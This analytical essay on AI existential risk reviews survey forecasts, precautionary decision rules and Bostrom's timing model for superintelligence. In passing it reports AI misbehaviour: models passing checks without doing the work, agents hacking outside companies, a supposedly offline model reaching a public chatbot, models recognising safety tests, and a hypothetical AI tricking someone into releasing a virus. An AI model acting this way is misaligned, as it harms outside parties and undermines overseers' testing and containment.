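Good evidence supports the first part of this argument, since models do learn to pass checks without doing the work developers wanted. The step from unwanted goals to everyone's death is weaker. Rory Svarc, another critic, notes that countries have conflicting goals and seek power without always destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they are roughly matched, whereas humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They also acknowledge that some traditional arguments for instrumental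 convergence may fail under standard decision theory if nothing is known about the AI's goals. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about catastrophic risk, re-examined the theory behind instrumental convergence in 2019 and concluded that it partly holds up but that its predictions are uncertain. These arguments justify serious concern about superintelligence, but not near-certainty that it would kill everyone.

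Others doubt that AI would have the physical means to kill everyone. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that AI depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep them alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, manufacturing and construction were all automated, and each step towards that would give people a chance to intervene. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but people would have to act on it even though they would be making money from the automation.

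The same dispute arises over biological weapons. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced step makes the whole thing collapse. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter AI could trick someone into building and releasing a virus. The AI would then not need to do the physical work itself, but the virus would be just as hard to make.

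Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless people reform them. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

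This mainly casts doubt on the first of the two premises, because AI would gain power only as fast as people and institutions gave it power. That is persuasive for medicine and most paid work, but less so for an AI that acts without permission. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July, for example, had not given them access. For such risks, Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad set of defences in which society's resilience is central and alignment is only one part.

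### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers*. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends this figure by pointing out that four differently worded questions got similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for one. The question with the 10% median was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the median should have been lower, if anything. Different people answered the narrower and broader questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the gap suggests that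 the medians are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

Optimism and concern also overlapped among researchers more than the public debate suggests. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought AI that outperforms humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

In a newer round of the survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median estimate doubled to 10% and the mean was 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Because the response rate was only 10%, the results could be skewed if worried researchers were more or less likely to answer than others. AI Impacts also thinks researchers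 at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions. Respondents gave similar answers to several wordings, but this does not resolve the objection because all the wordings mentioned extinction. A team at University College London avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". But the open question does not measure how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction might still name misinformation as the biggest worry because it is already happening.

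Expert panels offer a more careful alternative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who regularly make forecasts with precise definitions and deadlines. In the panel's ninth round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Their answers, given in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

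In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts in late 2025, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. These estimates seem to conflict with the LEAP result, but the definitions differ. In this study, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, while the LEAP question required more than 800 million deaths.

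| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Usually none | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Usually none | 10% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
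| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Different definitions and deadlines could explain much of the gap between AI Impacts and LEAP, but not the gap between LEAP and Hubinger, a safety researcher whose estimate appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If AI killed everyone within a decade, it would also have killed more than 10% of people by 2050, which is the event LEAP considered. So anyone who agrees with Hubinger must put the chance of that event above 10%, at least five times the panel's figure.

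### Why informed people still disagree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 22 people together to work out why they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group were all specialists in the field, and their median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and their median was 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The participants also looked for the questions that would change their minds most if answered by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

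The two groups were much closer when they looked further ahead. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through outcomes such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than those in the earlier estimates, so the two pairs of figures are not fully comparable. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to be about when disaster might come.

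A small yearly risk of catastrophe can add up to a large total over a long period. The LEAP experts' estimate of 2% by 2050 is equivalent to a chance of about 0.08% each year, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. If that chance stayed constant for a thousand years, the total would be 57%. It probably would not stay constant, since people might learn to control AI or AI might become more dangerous. But the calculation shows that Cappelen and colleagues, who look thousands of years ahead, could accept LEAP's figure for 2050 and still believe the overall risk is much higher.

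Forecasters also differ over the reference class, the set of past cases from which they take a starting estimate. Those who see AI as a new technology can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while those who see it as a more intelligent species can point to the many animals that humans have driven extinct. Richards and colleagues reject the comparison with species. They argue that intelligence does not decide extinctions, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill off many species that were more intelligent. The record of past technologies is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe one that had wiped out humanity.

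When precedents are this poor, estimates depend heavily on how far people trust theory. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from how training works and what goals imply. Many superforecasters start from how rarely predictions of extreme change come true, and they want strong evidence before moving far from that. This approach has worked well for questions about elections and wars, which resemble earlier ones, but nobody knows how well it works for something unprecedented. However, long theoretical arguments have a poor record when nobody can test the intermediate steps.

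Some sceptics may not know the arguments. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about them. In the Institute's experiment, sceptics discussed the arguments at length with people who believed them and barely changed their estimates, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of scepticism.

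Money and reputation may also influence estimates, though it is unclear in which direction. Some people suspect that AI companies talk about doom to make their products seem powerful. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the fear was real and "not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times, he also said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in public while others express fear in private. Harford (2026) says in *The problem with P(doom)* that a bold forecast can win attention and boost a reputation even if it turns out wrong. Social ties could also influence estimates. People who fear AI tend to take jobs in AI safety, where most of their colleagues agree with them, while researchers who think the fear is silly have little reason to join them.

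### What a probability means without a track record

A probability of human extinction is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% thinks extinction is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can check that number the way they can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain, by counting whether it rains on about one in ten such days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" while also saying that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. These statements are compatible because he was reporting how worried he is, without a method that would lead others to the same figure.

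A decade without a catastrophe would not settle the disagreement either. If one forecaster had put the chance of catastrophe in that decade at 10% and another at 1%, someone who had trusted them equally should then favor the second by only 52% to 48%. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and these estimates do not meet that standard.

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this by forecasting smaller disasters too. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook has AI models forecast a range of harms, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, and their accuracy on the smaller harms will become clear over time. Harford reports that the models put the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A good record on small harms would be some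 reason to trust these figures, but not a strong one, because a superintelligent AI might cause harm in ways that smaller accidents don't reveal.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that governments should not rely on such numbers because they do not come from any validated method and make vague fears look precise. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch does not provide. This objection seems right about exact figures, but it applies to low estimates as much as high ones. LEAP's 0.3% is no better validated than Hubinger's 10%, so a government that ignored both would still not know that the risk was small. Some decision rules do not use probabilities. For those that do, conditional estimates, such as how much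 safer humanity would be if alignment worked, are the most informative because people can then argue about the reasons for each step.

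## Does uncertainty about the outcome justify caution?

Forecasters disagree about the chance of catastrophe, so a developer planning a larger training run must either choose a probability to act on or follow a rule that works without one. Many people feel that if nobody knows whether something is deadly, it is safer to leave it alone. The precautionary principle is a family of rules based on this feeling. They hold that lack of proof of serious harm is no reason to forgo protection against it. The mildest of these rules are hard to reject but require little. The strictest would stop large training runs altogether, and they have serious problems. A separate, stronger argument is that waiting is worthwhile if people will learn something in the meantime, though in some conditions this argument favours going ahead.

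### What precaution would require of a developer

Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, traces the precautionary principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse governments from taking "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version of the principle. Applied to AI training, it would allow a developer to go ahead with a run ten times larger than its last. But the developer could not refuse to guard the model against theft, monitor it during training or let outsiders test it merely because nobody had proved that the model would be dangerous.

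The Wingspread statement of 1998 is much stronger, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Under it, a developer would have to show that a larger training run was safe before starting it. The 2023 pause letter sets the same kind of standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

It is reasonable to place the burden of proof on the side whose errors would do more harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) gives the example of criminal courts, which make the prosecution prove its case because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Emergency rooms have the opposite priority and accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Price uses this reasoning to argue that people who dismiss existential risk from AI need a far better case than people who raise it. The same reasoning supports placing the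 burden on developers, who also know the most about their models and profit from them.

But who bears the burden of proof matters little until someone sets the standard of proof. A drug company can meet its burden by giving the drug to a few thousand people and counting the side effects. No such trial exists for extinction, and safety tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them. No developer could currently prove beyond reasonable doubt that a much more capable model would be safe, so requiring that proof would amount to a ban. If the standard were a set of tests and a monitoring plan, the leading developers could probably meet it, and the rule would be close to the weak version.

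A milder burden is to explain one's confidence rather than prove it justified. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sees this as an advantage of the survival stories that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe, because anyone confident that humanity will survive has to say which story they expect to come true and what they are assuming about AI and human institutions.

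### One decision under several rules

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, scaling up is worth +100 if it proves safe and −1,000 if it proves catastrophic, while holding back is worth 0 either way.

| | If scaling is safe | If scaling is catastrophic | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale up | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who trusts an estimate, p, of the probability of catastrophe can calculate the expected value of scaling, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, as 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p. This is positive when p is below 1/11, or about 9%. If these estimates applied to this decision, the LEAP panel's 2% would favour scaling, and Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would favour holding back.

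Two well-known decision rules don't use probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. Here that is holding back, since 0 is better than −1,000. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice in the same circumstances. The maximum regret is 1,000 for scaling up, if it ends in catastrophe, and 100 for holding back, if the caution was unnecessary. This rule therefore also picks holding back.

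If people treat all outcomes as equally likely when they have no evidence about the probabilities, their answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities. With two outcomes, one good and one catastrophic, catastrophe has a probability of 50% and scaling has an expected value of −450. But someone who lists ten ways for scaling to go well and one way for it to go badly would give catastrophe a probability of 1/11, at which scaling breaks even.

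Maximin and minimax regret depend on which possibilities people include. Suppose that a pandemic worth −1,000 might come and that only advanced AI could prevent it. The worst result of holding back is now also −1,000, so maximin no longer favors holding back. Minimax regret now favors scaling. If the pandemic comes and AI would have been safe, holding back gives −1,000 where scaling would have given +100. The regret is 1,100, slightly more than the 1,000 for scaling into catastrophe.

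Neither rule takes account of how likely the pandemic is, so a far-fetched one would have the same effect as a probable one. In an expected-value calculation, the effect grows with the pandemic's probability. A 1% chance of the pandemic raises the break-even probability of an AI catastrophe from about 9% to 10%, and a 10% chance raises it to about 18%.

Assigning a value of zero to holding back is also a simplification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. On that view, doing nothing is a loss.

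### The case for caution

Price's main claim is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that made its boosters had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers backed them at first but gave way under pressure from NASA. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

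Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment gave a median estimate of 0.12%, which is 12,000 times higher. Their estimate covers the rest of the century, whereas the aviation rate covers a single flight. But if a thousand large training runs shared the risk equally, each would still carry about 12 times the limit.

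Price is surely right that nobody should ignore a risk of this size, but a developer can take a risk seriously and still run it, so his principle alone doesn't imply that the developer should stop. An expected-value calculation already justifies stopping at a lower probability when the catastrophe is worse. If the catastrophe in the table were worth −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the break-even probability would fall from 9% to 0.01%. Unlike Price's principle, the calculation also counts the benefits. Airlines had to count them too, because they could avoid every crash only by never flying.

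The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers what to do under deep uncertainty, when no one can assign well-founded probabilities to the outcomes. Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Sunstein thinks AI may be an example. He asks what basis anyone would have for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

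Sunstein argues that maximin can be reasonable in such cases. He draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who imagines a choice between two gambles. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea of the odds. Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk, who would give up any benefit to avoid the slightest chance of disaster. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on probabilities ("the slightest chance") that, by assumption, nobody has.

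Sunstein recommends maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when their possible gains are not hugely different, and when playing safe means giving up little. AI seems to meet the first condition. The others are in dispute, and Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. His argument supports a short delay much better than a permanent ban, because a delay would give up less. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. More often, people can at least say that a probability lies within some range.

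### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of the strong version. In *Precautions & nature*, he argues that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms because precautions carry risks of their own. A rule against anything that might do serious harm would forbid a training run that might produce a dangerous model. It would also forbid stopping the run, because the model might have led to a vaccine that saved millions. Ethics Unwrapped applies this objection to AI and adds Sunstein's complaint that the principle is "hopelessly vague" about how much precaution is enough.

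Defenders can reply by limiting the principle to existential catastrophes, so that the loss of a vaccine no longer triggers it, however terrible the loss. Gardiner also requires a threat to be realistic, which would exclude the most far-fetched pandemics. These changes remove the contradiction in most cases, but not if a realistic pandemic could threaten humanity's survival and only AI could stop it. People would also have to agree on which threats are realistic, which comes close to estimating probabilities.

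Vredenburgh raises a problem that narrowing the precautionary principle does not solve. A precautionary rule needs some threshold of risk, and it can allow each decision in a series but forbid the series as a whole. Suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of catastrophe and each new training run adds 0.1%. The rule would allow each run on its own, but a hundred runs would carry a total risk of about 9.5%, so the rule would forbid them if decision-makers considered the whole series at once. Vredenburgh thinks the principle does not settle which view to take. Given how governments have handled climate change, she expects decision-makers to judge each decision separately.

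A government could deal with part of this by capping the total risk over several years and making developers share the allowance. A cap would be harder to apply to dangers that build up outside any one training run. Vredenburgh compares these dangers to banks gradually reducing their reserves until a shock they could once have survived caused a crisis. Armies, banks and power grids could all come to depend on AI without any single decision being large enough to trigger a precaution.

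### Can precaution allow any trade-offs?

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) formalized the charge of incoherence with two theorems, each showing that a version of the principle conflicts with other plausible requirements for rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) proved more general forms of both.

The precautionary rule in the first theorem has two parts. If one option is more likely than another to end in some catastrophe, people should reject it. If the two are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable. This rule conflicts with the requirement that, other things being equal, making a worse outcome less likely and a better one more likely is an improvement. For example, one plan might have a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a collapse that kills half of humanity, while another has these figures reversed. The rule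 accepts both plans because each has a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the second is clearly better. The conflict seems easy to avoid, since a defender of precaution can drop the second part of the rule and compare catastrophes by how bad they are. Stewart grants that some might do so.

The second theorem is harder to avoid. Its precautionary rule applies when two options both have a non-negligible chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and it forbids one if that option is sufficiently more likely to cause it. This conflicts with the requirement that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for the extra risk. Suppose that one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe and will probably bring modest benefits, while another has a 2% chance and will probably end most disease. If one percentage point is enough to trigger the rule, it forbids the second policy whatever its benefits. Anyone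 who would accept the second policy in even one such case has to give up the rule.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) objected that Peterson's proof assumes too much about how well people can compare probabilities and values. The principle's defenders mostly want to use it when such comparisons fail. Stewart's versions answer this objection because the contradictions remain even when the probabilities of some outcomes and the values of some options can't be compared.

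Boyer-Kassem's other reply is more successful. A person who believes that no ordinary benefit can justify a greater risk of catastrophe never accepted the requirement about trade-offs, so she does not contradict herself. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved further results of this type and concluded that how people should interpret them depends on what else they believe. The theorems show that a strict precautionary rule cannot allow a greater risk of catastrophe in exchange for an ordinary benefit even once. That makes the rule extreme but not incoherent, and most people would probably reject it once they saw an example.

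Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning in turn. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability that the evidence allows, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

Suppose, using the values in the table above, that the evidence allows any probability of catastrophe from 1% to 5%. Scaling then has an expected value between 45 and 89, which is always better than the 0 from holding back, so the rule selects scaling. If the evidence allows anything from 1% to 12%, the expected value of scaling ranges from 89 down to −32. Each option is best for some of these probabilities, so the first step rules out neither. The second step selects holding back, because its worst expected value is 0 and scaling's is −32.

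This rule suits AI better than plain maximin because it uses the whole range of expert estimates. But the highest credible estimate can decide the result, so people who disagreed about AI would instead argue about whose estimates were credible. Stewart notes that a stricter alternative reverses the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then considering expected value.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

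Caution can also go wrong when people do use probabilities. If losing humanity's entire future is a billion times worse than missing the benefits of a training run, then stopping the run is justified whenever the chance of that loss is above about one in a billion. Anyone could then stop the run, or almost anything else, by describing a disaster with a two-in-a-billion chance of happening.

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, describes a similar problem with spending on existential risks. If the possible harm is great enough, it always seems to justify another study and safeguard, until no money is left for clean water or for fighting antibiotic resistance. Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward or punishment is reason enough to live as a believer.

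Olle Häggström has answered the comparison with Pascal's wager. He argues that the wager fails because many religions make incompatible demands, and that its probabilities have little support, whereas those of existential risks have more. He adds that people who worry about existential risks want only a moderate effort to study them. Munthe replies that imagined catastrophes also make conflicting demands, and that any threshold for how well supported a probability must be to count is arbitrary. He also says nobody has explained why the effort should stay moderate if so much is at stake.

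Häggström's second answer works better for AI than Munthe allows. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 800, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing, so an argument for caution about AI does not need to rely on a tiny probability. The objection does count against anyone who thinks the risk is one in a billion and argues for caution because the loss would be so large. They must also consider the tiny chance that AI will save humanity from some other extinction, which would count just as strongly against caution.

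Munthe's own solution is to set stopping points for precautions at the start, even somewhat arbitrary ones. He recommends this because, as he points out, people are reluctant both to begin open-ended projects and to end them once they have begun. For a pause in AI development, that would mean naming the date or the research finding that would end it.

### When is waiting worthwhile?

A larger model may be impossible to recall if it escapes, if someone steals it, or if too many businesses come to depend on it. Developers who hold back can usually scale up later. This difference is itself a reason to wait, but only if people will learn something in the meantime that could change their decision.

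For example, suppose catastrophe has a 5% chance in the table above, so scaling now has an expected value of 45. Waiting reduces the benefit of safe scaling from 100 to 90. If research during the wait is certain to reveal whether scaling is safe, waiting has an expected value of about 86, because people will scale up only if it is safe. If the research reveals nothing, the expected value of waiting is about 36, because the benefit is smaller and the danger remains. Waiting is the better choice if the research has more than a 19% chance of detecting a real danger. This assumes that the research never raises a false alarm and that the delay itself creates no danger, which many critics of a pause dispute.

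Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model in which people learn by waiting. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be disastrous, and if it is, the disaster comes at an unknown time and some industries that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%.

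The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually. Industries in which a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. Companies that would bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. Surprisingly, if the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's power, faster improvement eventually makes slower adoption better. A disaster would then destroy more, and a short delay gives up little when so much of the benefit lies in the future.

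It is doubtful how far this result applies to larger training runs. In the model, people learn about the risk at the same rate however much they use the technology. But if only a far more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, ten years without one from weaker models would be poor evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider how widely industries use a technology, not how powerful developers make it, and the disaster they model can do permanent, growing damage but does not end the economy. Their result gives clearer support for releasing AI gradually than for training smaller models.

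Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed the assumption about learning so that people are more likely to discover a harm the more they use AI. He compared the best level of early adoption under this assumption with the best level if people could learn nothing.

| | People learn by using AI | People learn from research as time passes |
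|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Adopt more | No change |
| Irreversible, and AI looks beneficial on balance | Adopt less | Adopt less |
| Irreversible, and AI looks harmful on balance | May adopt a little, to find out | No change |

If people can stop using AI when it proves harmful, trying it early can be worthwhile even for pessimists. For example, the payoffs in the first table could apply over two periods, with results in the second counting for 90% as much. If everyone adopts AI in the first period, they discover whether it is harmful and can abandon it before the second. Trying it is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is below about 16%, compared with 9% if they could not learn this from the first period. The calculation assumes that people survive the first period. That is a fair assumption for the harms Gans mainly considered, such as misinformation and job losses,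 but his argument for moving faster does not carry over to extinction.

Both kinds of learning occur in AI. Researchers can improve their methods for inspecting and monitoring models without training a larger one, which favours waiting. But some discoveries came only from more capable systems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, which nobody could have observed before agents were good enough at hacking to do it.

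*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up an irreversible technology and learns both from scaling and from the passage of time. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it does not bear all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company may scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. For instance, a regulator might let training compute double in a year, then raise the cap after good results or freeze it after a serious incident.

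They prove that this speed limit guarantees society the best worst-case result, however the company might learn and whatever risk-loving preferences it might have. The company may go more slowly than the limit. If a company that likes risk does so, it probably has a reason that is good for society too, such as private evidence of danger. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

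The guarantee allows for the regulator's uncertainty about the company, but not about AI itself. To set the cap, the regulator must work out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, which requires assigning probabilities and values to the outcomes. Two regulators who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 20% would set very different caps.

Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause now looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents came a month later, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety anyway. The point about learning from scaling is better supported, because much of what researchers know about how capable models misbehave comes from models larger than GPT-4.

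How much a developer can safely learn from a larger training run depends on whether it can undo the run. Deleting the model undoes the run if the model has stayed on the developer's own computers, but not if it has already acted in the outside world. A small increase in compute with strong containment is therefore closer to Gans's reversible case, while a large increase with weak containment is closer to the irreversible one. Developers cannot yet assume containment will work, as OpenAI found when a model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training.

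## How much risk would the benefits justify?

How long we should wait depends partly on what people lose by waiting. The examples above gave safe scaling an arbitrary value of 100, but people who want faster progress think the real figure is enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might cure most of what kills them. Nick Bostrom has calculated that this prospect could make even a very high risk of extinction worth taking for people alive today. His arithmetic is sound, but it counts only the years of life those people can expect. Giving even modest weight to anything else greatly lowers the acceptable risk.

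### What faster progress might bring

Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* centres on the idea of fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom hopes for cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health. Nobody can measure such benefits yet, because they depend on systems that do not exist, but researchers can measure how well present systems do parts of the work.

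In October 2026, Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Starting from a patient's initial complaint, the system asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the tests the system chose would have cost a third to a half as much as the physicians'.

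These exercises used case files, and another AI system answered the questions. It could generate an answer when the file contained none. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases, they corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, so the answer key was unreliable. The study did not measure whether anyone lived longer. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, and its AI chief expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

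Even a fraction of that improvement in ordinary hospitals could save many lives. But Microsoft has already built the system that would provide it, so this benefit is not a reason to train a more dangerous one. Only the additional benefits of more capable AI count in favour of larger training runs. The greatest of these would be a treatment for ageing, but AI's ability to choose the right diagnosis from a list of known diseases is weak evidence that it will find one.

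### Risky surgery

Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health.

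Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

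If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is a break-even point. At a risk of exactly 97%, life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40, so people would gain an average of two years by accepting almost certain death. At a 50% risk, life expectancy would be 700 years.

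The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. With the shorter extension to 60 years, making later life twice as good would raise the limit on x from 33% to 67%. With the extension to 1,400 years, the same improvement would hardly change the limit, which is already close to 100%.

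Critics have called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. A larger figure would barely raise the limit, which cannot exceed 100%. How many people would receive the extra years matters more. If one person in ten did and the rest kept their 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. If one in a hundred did, the limit would be 25%.

Death is also the worst possible outcome in the model. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. But survivors might live in misery or permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the limit would be about 49%.

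### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

A patient may do better to postpone an operation until surgeons have improved. Bostrom's second model therefore lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Suppose that it starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, equivalent to a continuous rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after this many years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

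If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of research would reduce the risk by more than the loss from that year's ordinary deaths. If people have 40 years left to live on average, that loss starts at about 2.5% a year. The table gives results from the formula.

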